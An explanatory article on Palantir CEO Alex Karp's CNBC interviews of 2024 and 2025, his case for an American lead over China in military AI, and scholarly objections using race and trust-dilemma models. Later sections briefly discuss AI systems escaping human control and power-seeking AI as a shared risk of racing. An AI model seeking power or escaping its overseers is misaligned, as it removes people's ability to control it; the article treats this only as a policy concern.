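# Alex Karp's CNBC interviews of January 2024 and January 2025 on AI, defense and China

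## The two interviews: when, where and what was said

Alex Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells armies, intelligence services, other public agencies and businesses software for combining and analyzing data. In January 2024 he spoke to Andrew Ross Sorkin of the business news channel CNBC at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. On 31 January 2025 CNBC aired a second interview, conducted by its presenter Sara Eisen. In the year between the interviews, Palantir's market value more than tripled, Donald Trump returned to the White House, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model so capable and apparently so cheap that American technology shares fell sharply.

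### Karp and his company

Karp has no engineering background. He studied philosophy at Haverford College and earned a law degree at Stanford, where he met the investor Peter Thiel. He then wrote a doctorate in social theory, in German, in Frankfurt. In 2003 Thiel, Karp and several others founded Palantir. Pringle (2024), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp knows staff will keep quitting*, notes that the company had early support from In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the CIA. Palantir's first business was intelligence work, and Karp still says its purpose is to strengthen "the West", by which he means the United States and its democratic allies.

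A large organization usually keeps its records in many separate databases. An army, for example, may have satellite images in one, intercepted messages in another and the positions of its own units in a third. Palantir's software links those records, so that an analyst can call up everything the organization holds on one place, vehicle or person. Customers can then run AI models over the linked data to sort it or to suggest a next step. Palantir does not develop its own large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. According to The Information, it earns its money from software that works on top of other companies' AI. Karp therefore talks about AI as someone who builds applications with it, and a better or cheaper model from almost any American laboratory probably helps his business.

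That business has grown very fast. The Information puts Palantir's revenue at $533 million in the second quarter of 2023, about half a year before the Sorkin interview, when it was growing at 13% a year. For the third quarter of 2026, the company reported $2.3 billion, 96% more than a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). In that quarter, American companies paid Palantir $984 million and the American government paid $953 million, the first time that US business customers had paid more. The government figure includes civilian agencies as well as the armed forces, so the military part is smaller. As the company has grown, investors have raised its market value from $55 billion in March 2024, according to Pringle, to about $430 billion in November 2026.

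CNBC spends the week of Davos interviewing chief executives. On 16 January 2024 its morning program *Squawk Box* carried more than a dozen of these interviews, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Davos 2024* (2024) lists the heads of Bank of America, Intel and Chevron among the guests. Palantir supplies armies and spy agencies, but Karp also has reasons to speak to a business audience. The company has been publicly traded since 2020, so its shareholders watch the channel, and many of the executives and officials who walk past its pavilion on the Davos promenade are possible customers.

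Karp has also repeatedly used Davos to argue with his own industry. In a CNBC interview there in January 2019, he criticized technology companies that refuse defense work. Four years later he addressed employees, telling anyone unhappy with Palantir's dealings with Western governments and militaries, "Don't work here," as Gordon (2023) reported in *Palantir’s CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers*.

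### January 2024, with Andrew Ross Sorkin

CNBC released the Sorkin interview on 18 January 2024 as an episode of Squawk Pod, the *Squawk Box* team's podcast. The episode runs for 19 minutes and 27 seconds, including a discussion of Karp's remarks between Sorkin and his fellow presenters Joe Kernen and Becky Quick.

CNBC's *Squawk Pod Reports from Davos* (2024) describes the conversation in only one paragraph. It begins with Karp urging other business leaders to stand up to antisemitism, then covers how the Ukrainian military and the Israeli Defense Ministry use Palantir's technology, and Karp's expectation that the technology will keep solving geopolitical problems. Kernen and Quick then take up his views on leadership, AI and machine learning, and discrimination. The paragraph may not follow the order in which Sorkin and Karp talked. It quotes Karp directly only once, when he calls antisemitism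 "a canary in the coalmine", meaning an early sign that a society's institutions, including universities, are failing more widely. The rest is CNBC's paraphrase, written to attract listeners. Machine-generated summaries of the episode give more detail, but they can garble sentences or credit them to the wrong speaker, so only the recording can confirm Karp's wording.

Much of the conversation was about Israel and antisemitism. Hamas had attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing some 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages, and Israel's war in Gaza was in its fourth month. By mid-March the war had killed more than 31,000 Palestinians, Pringle wrote, citing Al Jazeera's daily count. In the United States, the war had set off a bitter dispute about antisemitism at universities, which is why Karp brought higher education into his warning.

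About a week after the attack, Palantir ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that, according to Jewish Business News (2024), read simply "Palantir Stands with Israel." Karp told investors soon afterwards that the company was on the ground in Israel and involved in "operationally crucial operations" there. In December, Palantir started a program to recruit Jewish students who felt unsafe on American campuses. Its board held its first meeting of 2024 in Tel Aviv, and in the week before Davos the company announced a strategic partnership with the Israeli Defense Ministry to assist in the war.

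On Wednesday 17 January, the day before CNBC released the episode, Karp hosted a gathering at Palantir's Davos pavilion for freed hostages and the families of people still captive in Gaza. Rachel Goldberg-Polin showed footage of Hamas abducting her 23-year-old son from a music festival, and an Israeli nurse, Nili Margalit, spoke about her nearly 50 days in captivity. According to Jewish Insider's *Palantir convenes high-level gathering in Davos to support Israeli hostages* (2024), the audience included the chief executives of Amazon and Dell. Sorkin, who also writes for the *New York Times*, attended too. His attendance helps to explain why so much of an interview with a software executive was about this subject, though it doesn't show how hard he pressed Karp.

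Karp had been making this appeal to other executives for weeks. In December 2023, at the Reagan National Defense Forum, a yearly meeting of officials and military contractors in California, he complained that corporate America was silent on Israel. The only companies he could name that had been publicly pro-Israel were Palantir and two other defense contractors, Booz Allen and Anduril. Fox Business' *Palantir CEO Alex Karp trashes corporate America for silence on Israel* reports these remarks, which give a fair idea of the complaint CNBC summarized in January but are not a record of what he said to Sorkin.

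He gave his fullest explanation in March 2024, in a separate CNBC interview for "Money Movers". He said Israel was "not a commercially relevant part of our business" and that companies kept quiet because speaking up might be controversial in their much bigger markets. He added that Palantir had lost employees over its position and would lose more. The claim about money is plausible, since Israel is a small market next to the United States. But Palantir still had an interest in taking this position, because it had agreed two months earlier to help the Israeli war effort, and a reputation for standing by a customer at war has some value to a firm that sells to other armies.

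CNBC's description of the episode gives less space to Palantir's work for Ukraine, although that work was older and by some measures more important to the company. Karp met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in June 2022, a few months after the Russian invasion and before the head of any other large Western company did. Palantir at first supplied software and staff for free, and Ukraine's allies later helped to cover the cost. DefenseScoop's *Palantir CEO to those who don’t support U.S. military work* reported that Karp said at Davos in 2023 that the company was aiding Ukraine "philanthropically" with MetaConstellation, its software for working with satellite data. By the time Karp sat down with Sorkin, armies were using Palantir's products in two wars.

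The public text of the Sorkin interview contains almost nothing about AI in Karp's own words. Axios' *Palantir CEO Alex Karp* (2024), published on 17 January 2024, gives a fuller record of a separate interview with Mike Allen, also at Davos that week. In it Karp predicted that about 95% of the world's top technology companies would be American within ten years. *Alex Karp to CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin*, an undated clip in the Grabien video archive, shows Karp telling Sorkin that the United States has to scare its adversaries. This is a blunt version of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing an enemy that it would lose more than it gains. Sorkin has interviewed Karp more than once, so the clip cannot be assumed to come from the January 2024 interview.

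### January 2025, with Sara Eisen

The Eisen interview aired on "Money Movers" on Friday 31 January 2025, the week after that year's Davos meeting, and was not part of CNBC's coverage of it. Fortune (2025), in an article of 23 January, reported that the banker Jamie Dimon had spoken to CNBC at Davos "this week". Karp does not appear to have given CNBC an interview at Davos that January. It is easy to place the Eisen interview there by mistake because he attended in 2023, 2024 and January 2026. *Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy’ humanities jobs* (Munis, 2026) reports that at the 2026 meeting he said people with vocational training would have more than enough work.

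CNBC called the conversation with Eisen an "extended interview" without giving its length. The program notes, CNBC's *Tech Earnings Fuel a Nasdaq weekly bounce back* (2025), list the new administration, developments in AI and the future of the company. CNBC also published a written article about the interview, which NBC San Diego republished, so the 2025 interview is much better documented than the 2024 one. The article quotes Karp directly on nearly every subject it covers, but mostly in fragments of a few words. It also omits Eisen's questions, so a reader cannot always tell how far Karp was volunteering a view and how far he was responding to her.

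The article leads with DeepSeek because of events earlier that week. On Monday, Nvidia, the maker of most AI chips, had suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in history after DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. Karp said the United States had to "run harder, run faster", and that he did not "really believe" the estimates of how little the Chinese model had cost. Palantir's shares rose more than 4% to a record on the day of the broadcast, which valued the company at close to $200 billion. It was due to report quarterly results the following Monday.

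Trump had taken office eleven days earlier. CNBC's reporter wrote that Karp had stayed out of politics in the presidential election, but during 2024 Karp had said he would vote against Trump, and the *Financial Times* had identified him as a major donor to Joe Biden. In the interview he was friendly to the new government, saying he was "pretty optimistic" that national security policy would focus on protecting American innovation from manipulation and theft.

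He also backed the administration in treating illegal immigration as a national security issue. People who had entered the country illegally should not "have a right" to stay, he said, especially if they had committed crimes, and decent Americans and Europeans had "no reason" to tolerate severe criminal activity in their societies. He had taken related positions before. In 2024 he argued that open borders bring the far right to power, and during Trump's first term he defended Palantir's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American deportation agency. The contract also means that he was commenting on a customer's policy.

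His remarks on Elon Musk concerned a gesture Musk made at an event for Trump's inauguration, which a number of historians and politicians took for a Nazi salute. Karp called the idea that Musk is a Nazi "completely absurd and a complete rewrite of history". CNBC's article mentions this alongside Karp's support for Israel, which he reaffirmed to Eisen, and adds that Musk too had supported Israel and visited the country shortly after the October 2023 attack. The passage leaves unclear whether Karp himself offered that visit as a reason.

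Less than three weeks later, Karp was on CNBC again. In the Squawk Pod episode *Palantir CEO Alex Karp* (2025), released on 18 February, he promotes *The Technological Republic*, the book in which he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska call on Silicon Valley to work with the government on defense. He covers some of the same topics with more time, and quotations from that appearance often carry the same label, "Karp on CNBC in early 2025".

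## Karp's case for an American lead in military AI and over China

Karp did not lay out his case for an American lead from start to finish in either CNBC interview. He gave Eisen parts of it, and the rest is scattered over his book and other interviews and speeches. In its strongest form the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of a hostile state.
2. China and other adversaries will build military AI whatever the United States and its allies do.
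3. A clear lead in military AI deters attack, while an adversary that took the lead could impose its own rules on free societies.
4. The United States should therefore develop and use AI faster, and accept some risk in doing so.

### The argument step by step

Karp sees the dangers of AI as a reason to develop it faster, whereas many people who share his concern want companies to slow down. He told Eisen that "technology is not inherently good" and could pose threats in the hands of adversaries, according to the CNBC report that NBC Chicago carried. The dangers he names elsewhere are mostly social: surveillance, lost jobs and political unrest. He says little in these remarks about humans losing control of AI systems, which worries many AI researchers. This omission matters because winning a race may protect a country from its rival's AI but wouldn't obviously help it keep control of its own.

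In the published accounts of the two CNBC interviews, Karp never quite says that adversaries will build military AI regardless. The clearest statement of that view is in a 22-point summary of his book *The Technological Republic*, which Palantir posted on X in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the summary says that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about whether to build advanced AI weapons. Karp has also said of China, Russia and Iran, "They are working together against us" (quoted in NonZero Newsletter). In July 2023, when Karp was already promoting military AI, Fortune (2023) noted that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed a pause in AI development because he thought it would only help China. Both men had a financial interest in military AI.

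Most of Karp's argument depends on this claim. If it is true, military AI will exist whatever the West does, and the West can only decide whether to have such weapons itself. The danger of the technology is then a reason to develop it quickly.

Karp explained his view of deterrence most fully to Maureen Dowd of the *New York Times* in 2024, between the two CNBC interviews. "Are we tough enough to scare our adversaries so we don't go to war?" he asked. He thought the United States would very likely have to fight China, Russia and Iran at once, and that autonomous weapons were the best way to prepare. He considered the West and its adversaries equal in technology, but thought the West would probably never use nuclear weapons, whereas its adversaries might. On this view, nuclear weapons protect the West less than they seem to, so it needs a lead in weapons it would be willing to use. The 2026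 summary contains a similar claim, that the atomic age is ending and that AI will be the basis of the next era of deterrence.

Karp also makes a practical complaint in the undated clip where he tells Sorkin that America must scare its adversaries. In Grabien's excerpt, he compares American technology to the jazz scene of the 1950s, with hardly any serious competition abroad. But he says the country struggles to get technology it already has into old systems, partly because politicians care about which company is in whose district. So he thinks the United States could lose its military advantage even while its companies stay ahead.

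Karp made the point about coercion in November 2025, when he told Axios that "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead." He didn't explain how a Chinese lead would take rights away from Americans. Conquest seems the least likely way. More plausibly, a state with a decisive military advantage could dictate terms to other countries on trade, territory or technology without fighting.

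Karp stated his conclusion in the January 2025 interview, where he called for running faster and demanded "an all-country effort." His claim about danger is in the same interview, but the claims about adversaries and deterrence that connect the danger to the need for speed come from elsewhere.

### January 2024: American dominance

CNBC does not mention a race with China in its description of the Sorkin interview. Karp's conversation with Mike Allen of Axios that week is a better guide to how he saw the competition at the time.

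Karp expected America's advantage to compound, so he forecast that about 95% of top technology companies would be American. Europe had few big technology companies and an "anemic" startup scene, so he expected the United States to capture "almost all the value" of AI. Axios does not report how he defined a top company, which makes the forecast hard to check. He also expected AI to bring very large economic growth to only a handful of countries and companies, which would cause political and social "dislocation". He preferred this to a pleasant political situation without growth.

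Karp applied the same reasoning to armies. He said a "strong military gets stronger", while people in a weaker position "get much weaker". If he is right, even a small lead is valuable, because it grows and becomes harder to close. The same reasoning also gives a country that is already ahead grounds for confidence, and Karp sounded confident in January 2024. Axios' account of the interview does not mention China by name.

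Karp said somebody had to tell technology companies with customers in authoritarian countries that "you cannot work in America and with their adversaries", and he threatened to "screw" any that tried. This follows from his argument, since a company that sells the same AI to both sides reduces the lead that is supposed to deter war. The restriction would have affected mainly other firms, because Palantir had said when it listed its shares in 2020 that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party.

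### DeepSeek and January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On many mathematics and programming tests, it scored close to the best model OpenAI then offered the public. DeepSeek also made R1 open-weight, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone could run or modify it.

The famous cost figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the December 2024 model on which it built R1. The company put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, based on the rental price of the chips. This covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Investors were still alarmed, because if a Chinese company could train a model this good for so little, American companies might be spending far too much on chips.

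On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value. Fortune (2025) reported that American stocks as a whole lost more than $1 trillion. Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call" for American industry, and his AI adviser David Sacks said the country could not be complacent.

Karp's interview with Eisen aired four days later. CNBC's report does not explain why he didn't believe the cost estimates. He may have thought the figure was false, or that it was accurate but left out most of DeepSeek's spending. The second doubt is easy to defend, because DeepSeek itself had said that the figure excluded earlier research.

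He also said that tools like DeepSeek had "woken up" the technology world to the threat of second movers, companies that catch up cheaply because others have already done the expensive work. He therefore wanted national security policy to protect American innovation from theft. Karp does not accuse DeepSeek of theft in CNBC's report, but Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, does in Constellation Research's *Palantir CTO*. Sankar calls DeepSeek's engineering "exquisite" but says the company "absolutely" stole a lot through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. He also suspects that buyers in Singapore were helping China get around American limits on chip exports.

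Sankar's remarks probably also explain what Karp meant by an "all-country effort". Sankar called the AI race "winner-take-all" and said that winning would take a national effort well beyond the Defense Department. CNBC's report doesn't mention a program or budget for the effort Karp described.

Karp's doubts about DeepSeek's reported cost are somewhat at odds with his call for speed. If DeepSeek had spent much more than people believed, and had copied some of its work from American companies, then China was further behind than investors feared. Karp's best reply would be that a lead a rival can copy within months won't deter anyone for long, so the United States has to guard its work and keep producing more.

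At Davos in January 2024, Karp talked about how completely American companies would dominate. A year later he still called the United States the "single best tech scene in the world", but he also described a competitor close behind. DeepSeek probably didn't change his mind, because he had already told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the West and its adversaries were technologically level. In an undated talk that Better reports, he called China and Russia "highly worthy" adversaries that could match or surpass American products "if we're not careful". He seems to have held both views all along, stressing American dominance when he talked about business and the strength of America's adversaries when he talked about war. The DeepSeek news, and perhaps Eisen's questions, led him to stress the second in January 2025.

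### From *The Technological Republic* to late 2026

In *The Technological Republic* (February 2025), Karp and Zamiska locate the danger inside the United States. They complain that Silicon Valley gave up its old partnership with the government to work on "trivial yet solvable inconveniences" (Ma, 2025, *Top Palantir execs slam Silicon Valley*). In a summary Palantir posted later, they write that engineers owe a "moral debt" to the country that made their industry possible. They describe the advantage of the United States and its allies as "enduring yet fragile" (quoted in Fortune, April 2026).

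Project Maven, a Pentagon program to bring AI into military work, is an example of what they fear. Google declined to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. The book thus adds to what Karp told Eisen by arguing that the United States could have the best engineers in the world and still lose its lead if they refused to work on weapons.

In June 2025, Karp told CNBC's "Squawk on the Street" that "my general bias on AI is it is dangerous" and that "either we win or China will win," according to OODA Loop's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous*. He thought the United States was ahead. In the same interview he warned of "deep societal upheavals" if the industry didn't work very hard to make AI good for employment (Fortune, 2025). Presenting only an American or a Chinese victory makes his case more urgent, but it leaves out the possibility that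 neither country wins, or that the two stay roughly level for decades.

In November 2025 Allen interviewed him again, for "The Axios Show", and asked what could go wrong with AI. Karp replied that "we need to absorb a lot of risk", because AI would go right or wrong either for America or for China. Both Axios' *Alex Karp unplugged* (2025) and Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning* quote him as saying there would be "very different rules depending on who wins". Gizmodo's headline is harsher than his words, since he conceded that surveillance carried "huge dangers" and claimed only that Americans would have fewer rights if their country fell behind.

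Still, Karp answered questions about harm at home by pointing to China, and he didn't say how much risk would be too much. This argument could justify almost anything less harmful than a Chinese lead. He also told Allen he was worried that America would fail to dominate because of too much "discussion about human rights". That complaint is odd because he gives the protection of rights as a reason to win.

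Eisen interviewed Karp again while the United States was fighting Iran, on 10 June 2026 according to the title of CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, *CNBC's interview with Palantir CEO Alex Karp June 10th 2026* (2026). Karp said that Palantir's Maven platform, which combines military data and applies AI to it, gave American troops a "massively unfair advantage" and "scares our adversaries". He credited low American losses to the soldiers' bravery and ingenuity, along with Palantir's technology. He also called the Iranians, the Russians and the Chinese Communist Party "exceedingly talented technical people". If his account is accurate, it is evidence that AI helps an army fight, but weaker evidence that AI deters war, since Iran and the United States went to war anyway.

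That summer, competition with China became a problem for Palantir's business. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported that American companies were turning to cheaper Chinese models, and on 1 July Karp told CNBC that the leading American laboratories charged too much. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the concern that Chinese open-weight models might contain technology from American laboratories. Karp had had a similar worry after DeepSeek. But Palantir urged the Trump administration not to ban open-weight models, and Karp said they were often the best option for its customers. "This revolution has taken off, and you can't put it back in the bag," he told Fox Business on 27 July, as quoted in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp warns US not to copy Europe's AI regulations* (2026).

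In early September, at an event in North Carolina with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Karp shifted his focus from inventing AI to using it. He said the United States had "an enormous advantage of production", but that China, Japan and South Korea might face less political resistance to using the technology. According to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026), he rejected the "doom message" about AI but granted that it had "elements of truth". He said AI was not "100 per cent good", but that being left behind was "probably the biggest danger now".

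In January 2025, Karp told Eisen to worry about what adversaries might do with AI. By September 2026, he was more worried that Americans would refuse to use it, a problem Palantir sells software to solve. When the company reported its results in November, he extended the warning to its customers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp* (2026) quotes him saying that "every institution", public or commercial, was being sorted into "haves and have nots" by whether it had AI under its own control.

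## Objections to the race with China and to Palantir's part in it

Neither CNBC interview seems to have drawn a published rebuttal. CNBC followed the January 2024 interview with a discussion among its presenters. A year later, NBC Connecticut included Karp's call for more speed in an article on technology executives' reactions to DeepSeek, and said the executives were united by the need to beat China. Apple's Tim Cook sounded calmer in the same article, saying that "innovation that drives efficiency is a good thing." Karp's critics have mostly focused on his book, his company and what he has said elsewhere. Scholars have criticized the broader idea of a race between the United States and China, which Karp shares with much of the American technology industry.

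### Does racing make the danger worse?

The contest can be modeled as a game in which the United States and China each choose whether to race for more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend a great deal and end up level. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, but they fit Karp's view of the contest fairly well. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

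*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who say "they" will build AI if "we" don't are assuming what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

So far the game leaves out any harm that a race does to both countries. Suppose each loses 1.5 whenever either races, because racing makes a war or a catastrophic AI accident more likely.

| What countries A and B do | Payoffs to A and B, no shared loss | Payoffs to A and B, shared loss of 1.5 |
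|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4 and 0 | 2.5 and −1.5 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 and 4 | −1.5 and 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Racing alone is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so a country should hold back if it expects the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it should race too, since 0.5 is better than −1.5. It should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that the other will. The two countries need less trust to stop a more dangerous race. If the shared loss were 3, the required confidence would fall to 50%.

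Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this second game a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that it describes a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Root (2026) adds shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

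The size of the loss that both countries would share is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers: the United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, and both countries could lose control of the AI they build. The danger of war bears most directly on Karp's claim that a lead in military AI prevents war. Deterrence works only if the adversary can see that it would lose. Governments can count planes and missiles, but they have no good way to count AI or measure what it can do, so two governments might both enter a crisis believing they would win. Faster, more automated warfare would also leave them less time to find out that one of them was wrong.

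A government that saw its rival about to pull far ahead might even attack first. Rendall and colleagues have doubts, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Loss of control fits the second game best, because an AI system that escaped human control would be as great a threat to the country that built it as to its rival. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make this more likely by taking time and money away from safety research. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher.

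But much of this research is about superintelligence, and an army could buy a lot of Palantir's software without anyone training a more powerful model. The argument about losing control is therefore a serious objection to Karp's demand, after DeepSeek, that the whole country run faster, but a weak one to Palantir's existing military products. The argument about war applies to both his demand and those products.

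### Karp's reply, and whether China is racing

Karp replies, in the summary of his book that Fortune quoted, that America's adversaries will not pause. In the game, this means the other country is almost certain to race, so racing is the better choice with or without the shared loss. If Karp is right about the adversaries, pointing to a shared danger is not enough to answer him.

There is an exception if a second racer would add a lot to the danger the first has created. In the game above, holding back would become the better reply to a racing rival if the harm to each country from joint racing exceeded the harm from one country racing alone by more than 2. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same possibility in a more detailed model, which assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough,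 each prefers to pause even while the other races. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause currently looks small, though they think it is growing as governments and the public take the danger more seriously.

Some researchers doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is trying to get there first. They draw on the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer passage in which he calls the story largely "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win.

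"Fiction" is too strong a word for the whole contest. In 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used this plan to argue that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". However, one company's plan doesn't prove that the Chinese government is racing.

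Karp's claim is also narrower than the one these scholars reject. He says that adversaries will build AI weapons, which China could be doing without any interest in superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does little to refute this. The better objection is that Karp treats China's choice as fixed. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if enough Americans say that a race is under way, in which case Karp's prediction would help bring about what he predicts.

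### Could the two countries check on each other?

In the trust dilemma, each country needs good evidence of what the other is doing, but the two don't need to like each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop developing more capable AI, continue safety research and monitor each other. Both keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheated could advance. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months.

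As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In the example, they can sustain the pause for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain it for almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, not at all. The exact figures mean little, since Gan assumes most of the inputs. But the model supports Karp's point that a country holding back alone exposes itself to its rival. Karp would still have to explain why the United States shouldn't spend some of its effort on making inspection cheaper.

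In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose another way out of the race that doesn't require trust. They argue that major powers can already sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, for example with cyberattacks, and that this threat could discourage any country from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is meant to deter countries from trying to win the race, while Karp sees winning it as the way to deter war.

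Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider this kind of deterrence promising because it would slow both sides down, though they doubt it could stop progress for good. Deterrence could also become very dangerous, because if companies learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

### Is there one winner?

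Karp has said that "either we win or China will win". The harsher phrase "zero-sum AI race" comes from the title that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave its March 2026 conversation with him, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race*, and he may never have used it. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen has described the stakes similarly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

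Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that the race to build human-level AI is mainly between American companies. If he is right, these companies would feel pressure to cut corners even with the United States well ahead of China. Others doubt that any country could keep its lead. An article on the progressive site Common Dreams compares Karp's hopes for AI weapons with past predictions of permanent American nuclear superiority, and notes that nine countries now have nuclear weapons. The comparison is a reason to doubt that a monopoly would last, but it doesn't show that a temporary lead is useless.

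At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Gan's figure of six months is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement. It is still reasonable to use when considering what a lead of this size is worth.

A short lead is hard to widen by speed alone, because ideas spread. In Gan's model, about 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from what it picks up from the leader, and it picks up more when the gap is wider. A leader that speeds up therefore also speeds up its rival to some extent. Speed still matters, since a leader that advances more slowly than the follower could through its own research will eventually lose its lead. Slowing the spread of ideas also makes it harder for the follower to catch up, which supports Karp's point to Eisen about protecting American innovation from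 theft.

Whether a lead of a few months could be decisive depends mostly on how quickly AI starts to improve itself. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and it makes half of that progress in about the last three months. A rival six months behind would be less than halfway there when the leader finished, so the leader might briefly have an enormous advantage.

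If progress is steadier, six months is short compared with the time armies take to buy and field new weapons. The country that adopts AI faster could then be stronger even with slightly worse models. Karp's later emphasis on adoption over invention is consistent with this. That version of his argument is easier to defend, but gives less reason to think one country will win outright.

Karp faces a difficulty because a small lead is most likely to be decisive if AI progress accelerates rapidly, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of AI. Talk of a single winner may also increase that risk. Roussel and colleagues find that a stable pause becomes harder to reach when the winner's advantage is larger, and that the two countries are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level.

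### Palantir's interest in the argument

William Hartung, a longtime critic of American military spending, wrote in The Nation (2025) that Karp's approach would bring "billions of taxpayer dollars" to Palantir and similar companies. He also objected to Karp's use of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a model of national purpose. Laleh Khalili, reviewing *The Technological Republic* in the London Review of Books, said the book is effectively a "sales brochure". Echols (2024), in *Anatomy of a Silicon Valley Hawk*, summed up Karp's message as a promise that the good guys will win, "provided they rely on Palantir".

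Karp openly connects patriotism with profit. In November 2025, Fortune quoted him as saying, "Not only is patriotism right, patriotism will make you rich." He seems to regard Palantir's profits as a reward for having been right about the West. He may well be sincere, since Palantir took on military work when much of Silicon Valley wanted nothing to do with it. But the size of those profits won't reassure critics who fear that they shape his judgment.

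Palantir's commercial interest doesn't make Karp's argument wrong. But we would expect a company that sells defense technology to warn about foreign threats whether or not they were serious, so its warning alone is weak evidence, and we should look for evidence from people who don't sell such technology. Rendall and colleagues point to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats.

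Outsiders can study Karp's claim that China is building AI weapons, and the two-country game works the same way whoever describes it. His claim about how much Maven helped American troops against Iran is much harder to check, because Palantir and its customer hold most of the evidence.

Beating China and serving Palantir's business sometimes call for different policies. In July 2026, for example, Palantir opposed a ban on open-weight models. Someone concerned only with beating China might have wanted to ban at least the Chinese models, but Palantir's customers benefit from cheap models that they can run themselves. Karp had a respectable reason for his position, that nobody can recall a model once it is public, so the episode doesn't show bad faith. But it does suggest that his idea of what winning requires readily accommodates Palantir's interests.

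### Gaza, immigration enforcement and surveillance

Many critics object to what customers do with Palantir's software. Elizabeth Spiers wrote in The Nation (2026) that Israel's forces in Gaza and those fighting Iran had used it to choose bombing targets, "to devastating effect". She also criticized Trump administration contracts for tracking migrants and consolidating data on individual Americans, which the government might use to punish dissenters. The Week's *Why Palantir is fast becoming one of the world's most notorious companies* also reports Palantir's involvement in the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's short-lived cost-cutting office. DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that after the company posted its summary of Karp's book in April 2026, critics called it evidence of "techno-fascism".

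Some of these charges rest on firmer evidence than others. Palantir announced that it would assist Israel's war effort, and its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) isn't secret. But its public statements about Israel don't establish which targets its software helped to select, or how much officers relied on it. Spiers is concerned that the pooled data would let the government punish dissenters, but doesn't claim that this has already happened.

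Palantir's secrecy makes these questions harder to settle. Michael Steinberger, Karp's biographer, writes that Palantir's management "meticulously cultivated" the company's air of intrigue, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Our product is used, on occassion, to kill people'*. Some of the secrecy comes with intelligence work, but Palantir can't complain much if outsiders suspect the worst, because its management encouraged the mystery.

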